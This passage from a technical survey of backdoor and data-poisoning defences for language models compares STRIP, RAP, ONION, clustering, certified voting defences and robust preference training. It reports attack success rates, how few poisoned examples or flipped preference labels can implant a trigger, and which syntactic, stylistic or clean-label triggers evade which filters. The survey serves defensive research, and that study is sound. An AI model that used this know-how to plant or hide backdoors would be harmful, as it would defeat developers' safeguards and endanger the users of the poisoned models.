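With two labels, a copy that the model labels with 99% confidence contributes 0.08, and one at 60% contributes 0.97. A low average suggests a trigger. The defender computes $H$ for clean texts and chooses a threshold that gives an acceptable false rejection rate (FRR), the share of clean inputs that the test rejects. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that the test accepts.

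The formula averages the uncertainty of individual predictions. If the model confidently classified 50 copies of a clean review as positive and 50 as negative, $H$ would be low even though the label was unstable. This may be why the choice of replacement words mattered so much on IMDB. In that experiment, 600 of the 25,000 training reviews (2.4%) were poisoned. The backdoored model, an older type of neural network called an LSTM, had an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 85.0%, against 84.7% for a clean model. At an FRR of 3%, STRIP missed 10.3% of triggered reviews when the replacement words came from both positive and negative reviews, and 2.05% when they came only from reviews with the opposite label.

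On consumer complaints in ten categories, with 3% of the training set poisoned, the attack had an ASR of 99.5% without STRIP. With STRIP, the FAR was 3.5%, again at an FRR of 3%. When STRIP could reject only 1% of clean complaints, the FAR rose to 19.6%.

The IMDB trigger consisted of seven words. If STRIP replaces a random 70% of the words in each copy of a text, it replaces all seven in only about 8% of the copies, so part of the trigger survives in the rest. A one-word trigger disappears from 70% of the copies, and the predictions then vary as they would for a clean text. The image experiments exposed a different gap, because a trigger that works only on certain classes doesn't keep the predicted label the same under every perturbation. Gao and colleagues accept that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers under their assumptions.

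Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, replaced the random damage with one carefully prepared word. The defender chooses a label to protect, such as "positive" in sentiment analysis, and a rare word. The defender then adjusts only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, until adding the word lowers the model's confidence in the protected label by a moderate amount on clean texts. For a text $x$, protected label $y$ and added word $t$, the drop is

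$$\delta(x) = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid t + x)$$

The adjustment minimises the average, over clean texts with the protected label, of

$$\lambda\max(0,\; c_{\text{low}} - \delta(x)) + \max(0,\; \delta(x) - c_{\text{up}})$$

The first term penalises a drop smaller than $c_{\text{low}}$, and the second penalises a drop larger than $c_{\text{up}}$. The upper limit matters because a very strong word might also override the attacker's trigger. The model's confidence in a clean positive review might fall from 95% to 80%, while its confidence in a triggered one barely moves from 99%. For an FRR of 1%, the defender sets the threshold at the first percentile of the drops measured on clean texts, and RAP rejects any input whose drop is below it.

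Yang and colleagues compared the three test-time methods on BERT. They poisoned 10% of the training examples that didn't already have the target label. Every attack had an ASR above 95%, so the FAR is close to the ASR that remains after screening. The table gives some of their results, with thresholds set for an FRR of 1%. The attack on Jigsaw changed only the embedding of the trigger word.

| Dataset and trigger | STRIP: FAR | ONION: FAR | RAP: FAR |
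|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, rare word | 3.9% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| IMDB film reviews, sentence | 27.8% | 99.2% | 1.4% |
| Yelp reviews, rare word | 31.4% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon reviews, sentence | 1.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Twitter posts, rare word | 10.8% | 52.2% | 0.0% |
| Jigsaw comments, rare word (embedding only) | 68.8% | 27.2% | 9.7% |

ONION performs poorly on Twitter because offensive words also raise perplexity, so it deletes them along with the trigger and leaves nothing offensive for the classifier to detect. RAP leaves the text unchanged. It also needs the least computation of the three, with two predictions per input. STRIP needs one prediction for each copy plus one for the original, and ONION runs GPT-2 once for every word plus once for the whole text. However, RAP needs access to the model's embeddings, while STRIP needs only its output probabilities. Yang and colleagues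 also acknowledge that an attacker might train the model to be as steady on clean texts as on poisoned ones, which would remove the difference that RAP measures.

### Fluent and stylistic triggers

All the triggers so far were words or sentences that someone inserted. An attacker can also rewrite the whole text. A syntactic trigger is a particular sentence structure, and a stylistic trigger is a manner of writing, such as biblical prose. Graf and colleagues tested both on BERT, along with inserted triggers. They poisoned 5% of the training set for the inserted triggers and 20% for the rewritten ones. CUBE, a clustering method from 2022, stands in for activation clustering here, and the DPoE figures come from the researchers' own version of that method. These are the results on SST-2:

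| Defence | Rare word: ASR | Sentence: ASR | Syntactic: ASR | Stylistic: ASR | Clean accuracy (rare-word attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 100% | 95.6% | 86.4% | 91.5% |
| ONION | 18.8% | 92.8% | 93.3% | not reported | 87.8% |
| STRIP | 18.8% | 97.5% | 95.9% | not reported | 91.2% |
| RAP | 19.1% | 78.2% | 50.5% | not reported | 89.2% |
| CUBE | 15.4% | 65.7% | 90.1% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
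| DPoE | 9.3% | 12.5% | 90.6% | 85.1% | 91.4% |
| NPoE | 7.2% | 9.0% | 40.0% | 61.3% | 92.2% |
| Model trained on clean data | 8.3% | 10.9% | 27.2% | 17.4% | 92.3% |

Every method handles rare words reasonably well, but most fail on a syntactic trigger. ONION fails because there is no odd word to delete, and *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) points out that a syntactic trigger can't be found through a change in perplexity. A z-score filter that counts only words would have the same difficulty, though one that also counts sentence structures could still find the pattern.

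Rewriting a sentence to add a syntactic trigger can blur its meaning, and even the clean model in the last row, which has no backdoor, gives the attacker's label 27.2% of the time. NPoE's 40.0% is therefore only 12.8 points above the rate expected from a full repair. On stylistic triggers, NPoE's 61.3% is still far above the clean model's 17.4%.

RAP's 78.2% on a sentence trigger is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores that Yang and colleagues reported. The gap may come from text length, since SST-2 contains single sentences and their reviews were longer, or from the different poison rates, but nobody has isolated the cause. Defences often do worse in a competitor's benchmark than in their developers' own. A buyer should give more weight to the competitor's figure or, better still, test the defence on their own data.

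Results also vary widely between datasets. CUBE left the syntactic ASR at 90.1% on SST-2 but reduced it to 6.9% on OffensEval, a set of offensive social media posts. Rare-word triggers showed the opposite pattern, with an ASR of 15.4% on SST-2 and 96.1% on OffensEval. On TREC, a set of questions in six categories, CUBE left the syntactic ASR at 99.5% and reduced clean accuracy from 96.8% to 75.0%. Whether poisoned examples form a separate cluster evidently depends on the data, and a defender can't tell in advance whether they will.

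NPoE had a less obvious advantage in this benchmark, because its small models were trained on invented triggers of the same types that the attacks used, although not on the same triggers. Leaving out this training raised the syntactic ASR on TREC from 4.2% to 99.8%, but lowered the ASR on SST-2 from 40.0% to 12.9%. Graf and colleagues suggest that what the small models learn from the invented triggers carries over better in some cases than in others. A type of trigger the defender hadn't thought of could therefore be a serious problem, and these experiments don't include one.

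### Correct labels

Graf and colleagues' attacks change the label of every poisoned example, as do Yang and colleagues' data-poisoning attacks. Clean-label poison weakens some of these defences more than others because they work differently.

Clustering and spectral signatures look for examples that don't fit in with the rest of their label, such as a favourable review marked "negative" because it contains "cf". When the reviews containing "cf" are actually negative, the model can reach the right label from the content, and their activations may look much like those of other negative reviews. In the notation used earlier, $D$ shrinks. The denoising part of DPoE also stops being useful, since there are no false labels.

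The z-score counts how often "cf" and the negative label occur together, so 100 correctly labelled reviews give the same z-score of 10 as 100 mislabelled ones. It therefore makes sense to combine a z-score filter with clustering, but only for triggers that a defender can count. STRIP and RAP don't use the labels either, because they act after training, when the result depends on how strongly the finished model reacts to the trigger.

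### Very small amounts of poison

The benchmark poison rates are high. TREC has just under 6,000 questions, so a 5% rate means nearly 300 poisoned examples and a 20% rate means nearly 1,200. Wan and colleagues needed only about 100.

Clustering and spectral signatures depend on the share of a label's examples that are poisoned, so a fixed number of poisoned examples becomes harder to find as the dataset grows. Product-of-experts training may have a similar weakness. When Graf and colleagues doubled the poison rate in a mixture of three triggers, the attack success rate against NPoE fell slightly, probably because a stronger shortcut is easier for the small models to learn. The small models might fail to learn a weaker shortcut that the main model still learns, but Graf and colleagues did not test lower poison rates.

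The z-score depends on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the dataset. If about 20 texts contain an otherwise unused token and all carry the same label, that token stands out among 20,000 words, whether the dataset has ten thousand examples or ten million. This is useful because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. The advantage is lost if the trigger is a common word that also occurs in clean texts at a steady rate, because $m$ then grows with the dataset and the z-score for a fixed number of poisoned texts falls towards zero.

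## Why classification became the usual test, and what changes with free text

Researchers seldom explain why they test so many defences on classifiers. Cheng and colleagues give two reasons, one of them tentatively. Three others are inferences from the field's history and the cost of its experiments.

### Reasons for testing on classifiers

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a language model may learn a false link between a trigger and a target more easily in classification. That would explain why most attackers chose classifiers. Defenders then tested against those attacks. The most popular attack, as *WeDef* (2022) describes it, also needs labels, because the attacker changes them. Cheng and colleagues offer no experiment to support their suggestion, and newer results count against it. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, which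 suggests that at least some free-text backdoors are easy to teach.

The other stated reason is that classification is easier to measure. A classifier's output either matches the attacker's label or doesn't, so a short program can compute the ASR. Cheng and colleagues say the lack of agreed measures for text generation hinders benchmarks. Souly and colleagues' choice of experiments supports this point. They considered a jailbreaking backdoor ideal for their pretraining study, but a model without safety training completes harmful prompts anyway, so they could not have measured the effect until much later. They instead chose backdoors that make the model produce gibberish or switch into German, because they could measure both immediately.

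Classification probably also became the usual test because backdoor research began with images. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020), which introduced the BKI filter, notes that most earlier work concerned image classification. Sheng and colleagues explain that attackers can easily insert triggers into images, whose values vary continuously, but can't apply the same patterns to text. Defences were easier to adapt than triggers. STRIP, spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse (a search for hidden triggers) all began with images, and Zhou and colleagues list them among the known defences against particular attacks on language models. Image classifiers have a list of labels, so these methods transfer most readily to text that also has labels. That this history contributed to the focus on classifiers seems a safe inference,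 though none of these authors makes it.

Researchers also share test data. Sets such as SST-2 and AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, dominate Cheng and colleagues' catalogue. Their own benchmark of attacks used BERT, SST-2 and a poison rate of 10%, and ran on a public library called OpenBackdoor. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) proposes a very different kind of defence, but its published code takes its datasets from the same library. Reusing data saves work and makes results comparable, so early choices tend to persist. Cheng and colleagues consider traditional tasks such as SST-2 too easy for large language models, but report that researchers still use them to test most attacks on these models.

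The amount of training required probably also matters. To test a data filter, a researcher trains a model on poisoned data, cleans the data and trains again. Testing five attacks on four datasets with three random seeds requires 60 poisoned models and 60 repaired ones, which is manageable with BERT. By contrast, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models, the largest on about 260 billion tokens, and needed staff from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. Even for classifiers, *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) warns that defences that train several models may be impractical for some researchers.

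The influence of image research should fade as new people enter the field. But researchers starting the field today would still have reason to test on classifiers, because the experiments cost less and the results are easier to measure.

### What free text takes away

A label set gives the defender a list of possible targets. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that makes the model assign that label to every input, so a classifier with four news topics needs four searches. For free text, Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an answer of 100 tokens as typical, which allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different answers. A defender can shorten the list by guessing what an attacker would want, such as refusals or insecure code, but the search then covers only those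 guesses.

Labels also sort the training data into the groups that activation clustering examines. Hardly any two answers in an instruction dataset are identical, so if each distinct answer were treated as a label, almost every group would have one member. The defender could group the answers by topic or tone instead, but grouping by topic might not reveal a backdoor that changes the tone.

Correlation tests such as the z-score need each label's share of the dataset as a base rate, but a free-text answer that occurs only once has no useful base rate. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) looks for suspicious words associated with particular labels, then deletes each word and checks whether the model's label changes. With free text, deleting almost any word changes the answer slightly. If the model samples its tokens at random, the answer can also change for the same prompt.

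Finally, free text removes the agreement between models' outputs, which matters most for defences that rely on a majority vote. Nine classifiers can all answer "negative", but nine language models giving the same advice will probably word it in nine ways.

### Measuring success on free text

When a model generates free text instead of a label, the simplest test of a backdoor is to search the output for a particular string. Cheng and colleagues describe the attack success rate (ASR) for generated text as a measure of how well the output matches or contains the attacker's chosen answer. String matching can undercount or overcount successful attacks. A search for "I cannot help" misses a refusal worded as "That isn't something I can do", while a search for a company's name counts a warning against the company as promotion. String matching works best when the backdoor produces one stock sentence,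 but defences also suppress that kind of backdoor most easily.

A judge model can recognise different wordings. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether an answer complied with a harmful request. Judges make mistakes, and these affect the reported ASR in a predictable way. If the true ASR is $a$, the judge recognises a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of failures as successes, the reported figure is

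$$a' = ta + f(1-a)$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, the measured ASR is 73% when the true ASR is 80%, and 5% after a complete repair. The defender can estimate $t$ and $f$ from a sample of answers labelled by people, then solve for $a$. But if the defence changes how the model writes, the judge's error rates may change too, and the correction would then fail.

Souly and colleagues also used GPT-4o to select the harmful answers and refusals for their training data, which ensured that the examples were of the intended type. But if the judge consistently misclassified some kind of evasive answer as compliance, the trained model could learn that kind of answer from the data and then get credit for it in the test.

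Some researchers use a harmfulness score, which also reflects how useful or detailed the harmful answer is. Souly and colleagues caution that the model's general ability may bias such scores. If two models responded to the trigger equally reliably, the more capable one would score higher because it writes better answers. By the same reasoning, a defence that damages the model could lower the score without weakening the backdoor. A defender should therefore check the model's performance on ordinary tasks before concluding that the defence worked.

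For the gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues measured perplexity. They generated text from 300 prompts with and without the trigger and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, because degradation is noticeable at that level. In models trained with 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200. Perplexity is a suitable measure for gibberish, but it would barely rise if the backdoor produced a fluent recommendation of the attacker's product. The average also doesn't show how the damage is distributed, since a rise of 200 could mean moderate damage to every answer or a rise of 800 in a quarter of them.

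The switch into German avoids most of these problems. The language of an answer is easy to check and depends little on the model's ability, so Souly and colleagues propose the switch as a standard benchmark. They also report near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but incorrect trigger to which the model still responds in English. Without it, a tester couldn't distinguish a precise backdoor from a model that reacts to any strange phrase. But few attackers would want a model to switch into German, and a defence that stops this may not stop harmful behaviour.

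### Guaranteed protection for classifiers

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular output. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the usual method, known as DPA, for image classifiers. The defender divides the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DPA guaranteed the output for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it did so against only nine.

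The proof assumes the worst, namely that a single poisoned example gives the attacker control of the whole classifier trained on it. Let $V_1$ be the votes for the winning label and $V_2$ the votes for the runner-up. Each corrupted classifier can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The result is safe against $k$ poisoned examples if

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

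Suppose nine classifiers vote 7 to 2. The gap is 5, so $k$ is 2. Two corrupted classifiers can reduce the vote to 5 to 4, but three can turn it into 4 to 5. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee covers backdoors as well as untriggered poisoning if the trigger would have no effect on a model trained without poison.

Dividing the data by example offers little protection here, because an attacker with 100 poisoned examples can reach all nine classifiers. TextGuard, by Pei and colleagues, instead assigns each word to a group, and each classifier sees only the words in its own group, both in training and in use. A two-word trigger can then reach at most two classifiers, however many training texts contain it. It therefore cannot overturn a vote of 7 to 2, though a three-word trigger might.

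The guarantee therefore limits the trigger's length but not the number of poisoned examples. It concerns only the trigger's presence, so any false labels remain in the training data as noise. A syntactic or stylistic trigger affects words throughout a text, so it would probably exceed the limit. More groups would allow longer triggers, but each classifier would receive fewer words and the defender would have to train more models.

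Pei and colleagues tested TextGuard on three text classification tasks. In *CROWD*, Sun, Sen and Ruan (2024) developed another certified backdoor defence for classifiers.

### Guaranteed protection for generated text

Dividing a prompt's words doesn't suit a model that generates text, because a model that sees only a ninth of a question can't answer it properly. Ghitu and Wicker return to dividing the training set by example, but they still have to account for token order, because if an attacker changes one output token, every later token may change too. A separate guarantee for each position therefore isn't enough.

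Their solution is to have the models vote on each token. Each model proposes the next token, the majority choice is added to the answer, and all the models continue from the same text. The guarantee for a passage is only as strong as the weakest guarantee among its tokens. Each model can instead write a whole phrase before the vote, which is faster, but the votes are then split among different wordings and the margins shrink.

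Ghitu and Wicker define two kinds of guarantee. *Stability* means that an attacker with $k$ poisoned examples cannot change the output at all. *Validity* means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output, even if other changes are possible. Suppose 13 models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request, with seven for "I" and six for "Sorry". One corrupted model can change the winner, so the word isn't stable, but both words could begin a refusal. Making "Sure" win takes at least five corrupted models. If three switch from "I" and two from "Sorry", "Sure" wins with five votes to four for each of the others. With only four corrupted models, either "I" or "Sorry" would still have at least five votes. Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) finds this minimum number.

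Validity fits free text better, but the defender has to specify the harmful output in advance, whereas in classification the label set provides the possible targets. Ruling out one dangerous sentence also doesn't rule out paraphrases of it.

Ghitu and Wicker obtained their strongest result with a model that calls software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. This is almost the maximum possible with 500 voting models, so the models must have agreed nearly unanimously. The task resembles classification because they kept only the 150 most common tools. The guarantee also applies to wrong answers, and the models chose the right tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the untuned model.

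Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel on enough hardware would remove the delay but not the expense. Training only the last three layers made the system up to six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Open-ended answers are harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker also trained models of one to four billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), dividing the preference data into 20 parts. An ordinary majority vote guaranteed about the first six tokens of an answer on average with one poisoned preference pair, and half a token or less with nine. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised this to about eight tokens with one poisoned pair and one token with nine. Validity guarantees lasted longer, with TPA ruling out a particular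 unsafe answer for 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned pair and for eight or nine tokens against nine pairs.

A collective version of TPA kept the average above 21 tokens even against nine poisoned pairs. It considers 100 prompts together, because an attacker with a fixed amount of poison cannot corrupt the votes on all of them. It guarantees how many prompts are safe but not which ones, so an attacker who targets a single prompt could still succeed.

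The number of voting models also limits how many poisoned examples the defence can provably withstand. Guaranteeing stability against $k$ poisoned examples takes at least $2k+1$ models, regardless of the dataset's size, so 20 models can guarantee it against at most nine, and 250 would require at least 501 models.

Voting may help even when the proof doesn't apply. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the guarantee covers, voting lowered the ASR in all 24 comparisons with a single model. Where the single model's ASR was highest, voting reduced it from 48.9% to 5.7%. Each of the 20 voting models was trained on a twentieth of the data, so the poison rate was still 10%, but each had only a twentieth of the poisoned pairs, which may have been too few to establish the backdoor reliably.

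Ghitu and Wicker nevertheless list triggered backdoors as an open problem. The DPA argument appears to extend to them, since a large enough margin on a prompt containing the trigger should protect the answer to that prompt. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot check before deployment whether the margin is large enough.

### How much poison a test should contain

Souly and colleagues ran further experiments to test whether the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs is near-constant. On a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% and found that the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Similarly, in supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may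 offset the dilution of poisoned samples in pretraining, but that can't explain the fine-tuning result, because the model stayed the same size.

The near-constant finding has limits. When the researchers packed many poisoned samples into the same training batch, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because the model learns the behaviour only after a certain number of parameter updates. The experiments covered simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned samples. They didn't test preference data, so their results don't show that a few hundred corrupted preference labels would be enough regardless of scale.

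Even with these limits, the finding makes a fixed poison rate a poor basis for a test. The table compares 250 poisoned examples with the 1% and 10% rates researchers commonly use.

| Size of training set | 250 examples as a share | Examples at 1% | Examples at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Poisoning 1% of a small dataset may be a realistic test or even too mild, but doing the same to a large dataset assumes an attacker who can contribute thousands of examples. Such a test favours defences that use clustering, but it could disadvantage methods that repair the finished model, since more poison may produce a stronger backdoor. Results from tests with high poison rates are therefore hard to apply to large datasets.

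A better test would keep the number of poisoned examples fixed at, say, 100, 250 and 500 while the clean data grows from 10,000 examples to a million. Researchers should also report how many poisoned examples a filter misses. Li, Mekala and colleagues report that BFClass removes 95% of the poisoned samples in its tests on classifiers. At that rate, a filter would miss about 12 of 250 poisoned examples but 250 of 5,000, which may be enough for a working backdoor.

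## Protecting preference data, reward models and reinforcement learning

An attacker can plant a backdoor in preference data by changing only which answer is labelled as preferred when the prompt contains a trigger. A defender therefore has to check the preference labels as well as the text. Most methods for making preference training robust deal with annotators' honest mistakes, and few researchers have tested these methods against backdoors.

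### What one flipped pair does

A reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Developers usually train it with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

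where $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ converts the gap into a probability.

Suppose the reward model already scores the better answer 2 points higher. Since $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88, another correctly labelled copy of the pair pushes this gap up with a force of only 0.12, the size of the loss's slope at that point. If an attacker flips the copy's label, it pushes the gap down with a force of 0.88, enough to cancel about seven correct copies. If the attacker flips a share $q$ of many identical pairs, the forces balance when the gap is $d = \log((1-q)/q)$. With 1% flipped, the better answer still leads by 4.6 points. With half flipped, the two answers score the same, and with more than half flipped, the worse answer scores higher. The outcome depends on the share of flips among pairs that the model treats as alike, which can be very different from the share in the whole dataset.

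DPO compares the language model $\pi$ with a frozen copy from before the training, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

The bracket measures how much more training has favoured the preferred answer than the rejected one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its reference. The loss has the same shape as before, so a flip affects $z$ as it affected $d$, but here the push acts directly on the language model.

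*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) calculates how far flipping one preference label moves the parameters of a simplified "log-linear" model, which describes each answer by a fixed list of features and learns one weight per feature. A flip changes the gradient, which determines each parameter update, by a vector that stays the same throughout training. Its length is $\beta\lVert v\rVert$, where $\beta$ is a constant and $v$ is the difference between the two answers' features. A flip therefore has little effect if the two answers are nearly identical, but it can have a large effect if one is a refusal and the other is harmful. A reward model that is linear in its features has a similar property, but in a full neural network the change depends on the current parameters.

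The result also gives a minimum number of flips the attacker needs. Because Yang and colleagues limit each feature vector to length at most 1, one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. Cancelling a clean gradient of length 40 with $\beta = 0.1$ therefore takes at least 200 flips. The defender can calculate this minimum only for a target model they already have in mind, and the number of flips actually needed may be much higher.

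### Why filters for SFT data carry over badly

Flipping a preference label leaves the prompt and both answers unchanged, so a fluency check cannot detect it. A search for harmful text cannot detect it either, because a safety dataset is supposed to contain harmful answers as the rejected half of its pairs. Removing all of these answers would also remove the examples that teach the model to refuse.

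The attacker may still have to add a trigger to the prompt, which can make the attack detectable. Filters such as ONION depend on the trigger causing a large rise in perplexity. Rando and Tramèr's trigger, the string "SUDO", raised the perplexity of the prompts by 59%. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead used thousands of ordinary angry sentences, which the model learned to treat as a single trigger and which raised perplexity by 2.7%.

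Activation clustering and z-scores need classes, which preference data, like other free text, doesn't have. A defender could create them by having a classifier mark every pair in which the preferred answer is the more harmful one. If honest annotators produce such pairs 5% of the time, and all 100 prompts containing a rare token belong to marked pairs, the token's z-score is about 44. This adaptation is untested, and it would miss triggers such as angry sentences that share few words, and any harm the classifier doesn't recognise.

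RLHF adds a second training step, where the language model learns from scores on answers it writes itself, so the harmful text that the final model produces may never have appeared in the dataset. Checking the reward model on ordinary prompts can also miss the poisoning, since Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward model lost accuracy when the trigger was present.

### How much poison an attack needs

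The extra step usually makes the attack harder. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack can succeed by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data with DPO, but needs at least 4% with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found an even larger difference when they poisoned only the preference data and kept SFT clean. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, DPO reached an ASR of 100% when they flipped 2% of the pairs, though not at lower rates. With a reward model and PPO, flipping 5% had no meaningful effect. (Rando and Tramèr needed around 5% for their backdoor to carry over.)

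The PPO objective suggests a reason. PPO maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the SFT model's. The optimal solution multiplies the SFT model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the SFT model writes a harmful answer once in a million attempts and otherwise refuses. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward advantage of 1.4 would in theory be enough to make the harmful answer as likely as the refusal. But PPO learns only from answers the model writes during training, so it might never encounter the one that the poisoned reward model scores highly. DPO doesn't need the model to produce the harmful answer, because that answer is already in the training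 data.

Dutta and colleagues found a much smaller gap between DPO and PPO. They measured the ASR on trigger sentences that the model had not seen in training. With 1% of the data poisoned, the ASR for Gemma-2B was 61.7% under DPO and 57.3% under PPO. With 10% poisoned, it was 76.0% under DPO and 69.2% under PPO. The gap was probably smaller because they also used the poisoned data for SFT, so the model had already been trained to write harmful answers after the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues likewise found that combining SFT poison with reward-model poison could succeed when neither worked alone.

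A model trained with DPO can also learn a poisoned preference without reliably producing the poisoned answer. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned datasets that also improve benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use them. With SFT, the attack success rate on new prompts was between 82% and 100%. With DPO, the models learned the poisoned preferences, but the attack success rate on new prompts never exceeded 30%.

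Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be DPO's relative objective, which a small calculation supports. Suppose the log-probability of a harmful answer falls from −100 to −102 during training, while that of a refusal falls from −20 to −60. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $z$ is 3.8, so by DPO's measure the model has almost fully learned the poisoned preference, yet it is still far more likely to write the refusal. A defender who tests only whether the model ranks the two answers correctly could therefore overestimate the danger. Testing only a few generated answers could miss a preference that later training might bring out.

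Attackers can also have goals other than eliciting harmful answers. According to Guo and colleagues, RankPoison makes the model's answers much longer when the trigger appears. PoisonBench (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoned preference data, includes attacks that make models insert content chosen by the attacker into their answers. In its tests, the effect of poisoning grew with the logarithm of the poison rate, and larger models were not inherently more resistant.

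It isn't settled whether a fixed number of flips is enough as the dataset grows. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues (2025) that the number of added pairs needed to mislead the model grows in proportion to the dataset. This seems to conflict with the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found, but it concerns changing the model's policy as a whole, where every clean pair counteracts the attack. If no clean prompt contains the trigger, few clean pairs counteract the backdoor directly. Large preference datasets may therefore protect the model's general behaviour much better than they protect against a rare trigger.

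### Correcting for random mistakes

Honest annotators sometimes click the wrong answer. If they do so at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$, a developer can correct the loss. Writing $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ for the loss on the recorded label and $\ell(-z)$ for the loss on its opposite, the corrected version is

$$L_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

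This loss, averaged over the random mistakes, equals the loss on the correct labels because the contributions from wrong labels cancel. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) applied this loss to DPO in *Provably Robust DPO*.

The cancellation fails when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 preference pairs and the attacker flips the 100 whose prompts contain the trigger. The overall flip rate is 1%, so the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.01, but the flip rate on triggered prompts is 100%.

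The slope of the ordinary loss is $\sigma(z) - 1$. The slope of the corrected loss is

$$\sigma(z) - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

which comes to $\sigma(z) - 1.0102$ when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. At the start of DPO, $z$ is 0, so each flipped pair pulls the model towards the attacker's answer with a force of 0.5 without the correction and 0.5102 with it. The correction barely changes the loss on the triggered prompts, and the small change it does make helps the attacker. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 would reverse the poisoned labels correctly, but it would also reverse the other 9,900.

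The trigger would have less effect if it also appeared in clean data. With 400 correctly labelled pairs containing the same phrase, the flip rate among all pairs with that phrase would be 20%, and a model that judged them by the phrase alone would still favour the right answer. A developer can add such pairs only if they already suspect a particular phrase.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured in *SAFER* how much it matters which preference pairs are flipped, though they did not use a trigger. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. The smaller model, with a billion parameters, scored 92.3 for safety on a standard test. Flipping 5% of the pairs at random, or about 5,100, left the score at 92.8. Flipping about 510 pairs, chosen because they most strongly taught safe behaviour, lowered it to 83.1. Resistance to random flips is therefore poor evidence of resistance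 to an attacker who chooses which pairs to flip. The model's score for ordinary chat hardly changed under the targeted attack, so a general quality test would not have revealed it.

### Removing the most influential pairs

In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, proposed a defence that doesn't try to identify flipped pairs. It builds on the finding that each flip in a log-linear model changes the gradient by a fixed amount. A developer can calculate that amount for every pair before training, because the length of the change is the same whichever answer the label favours:

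$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert v_i\rVert$$

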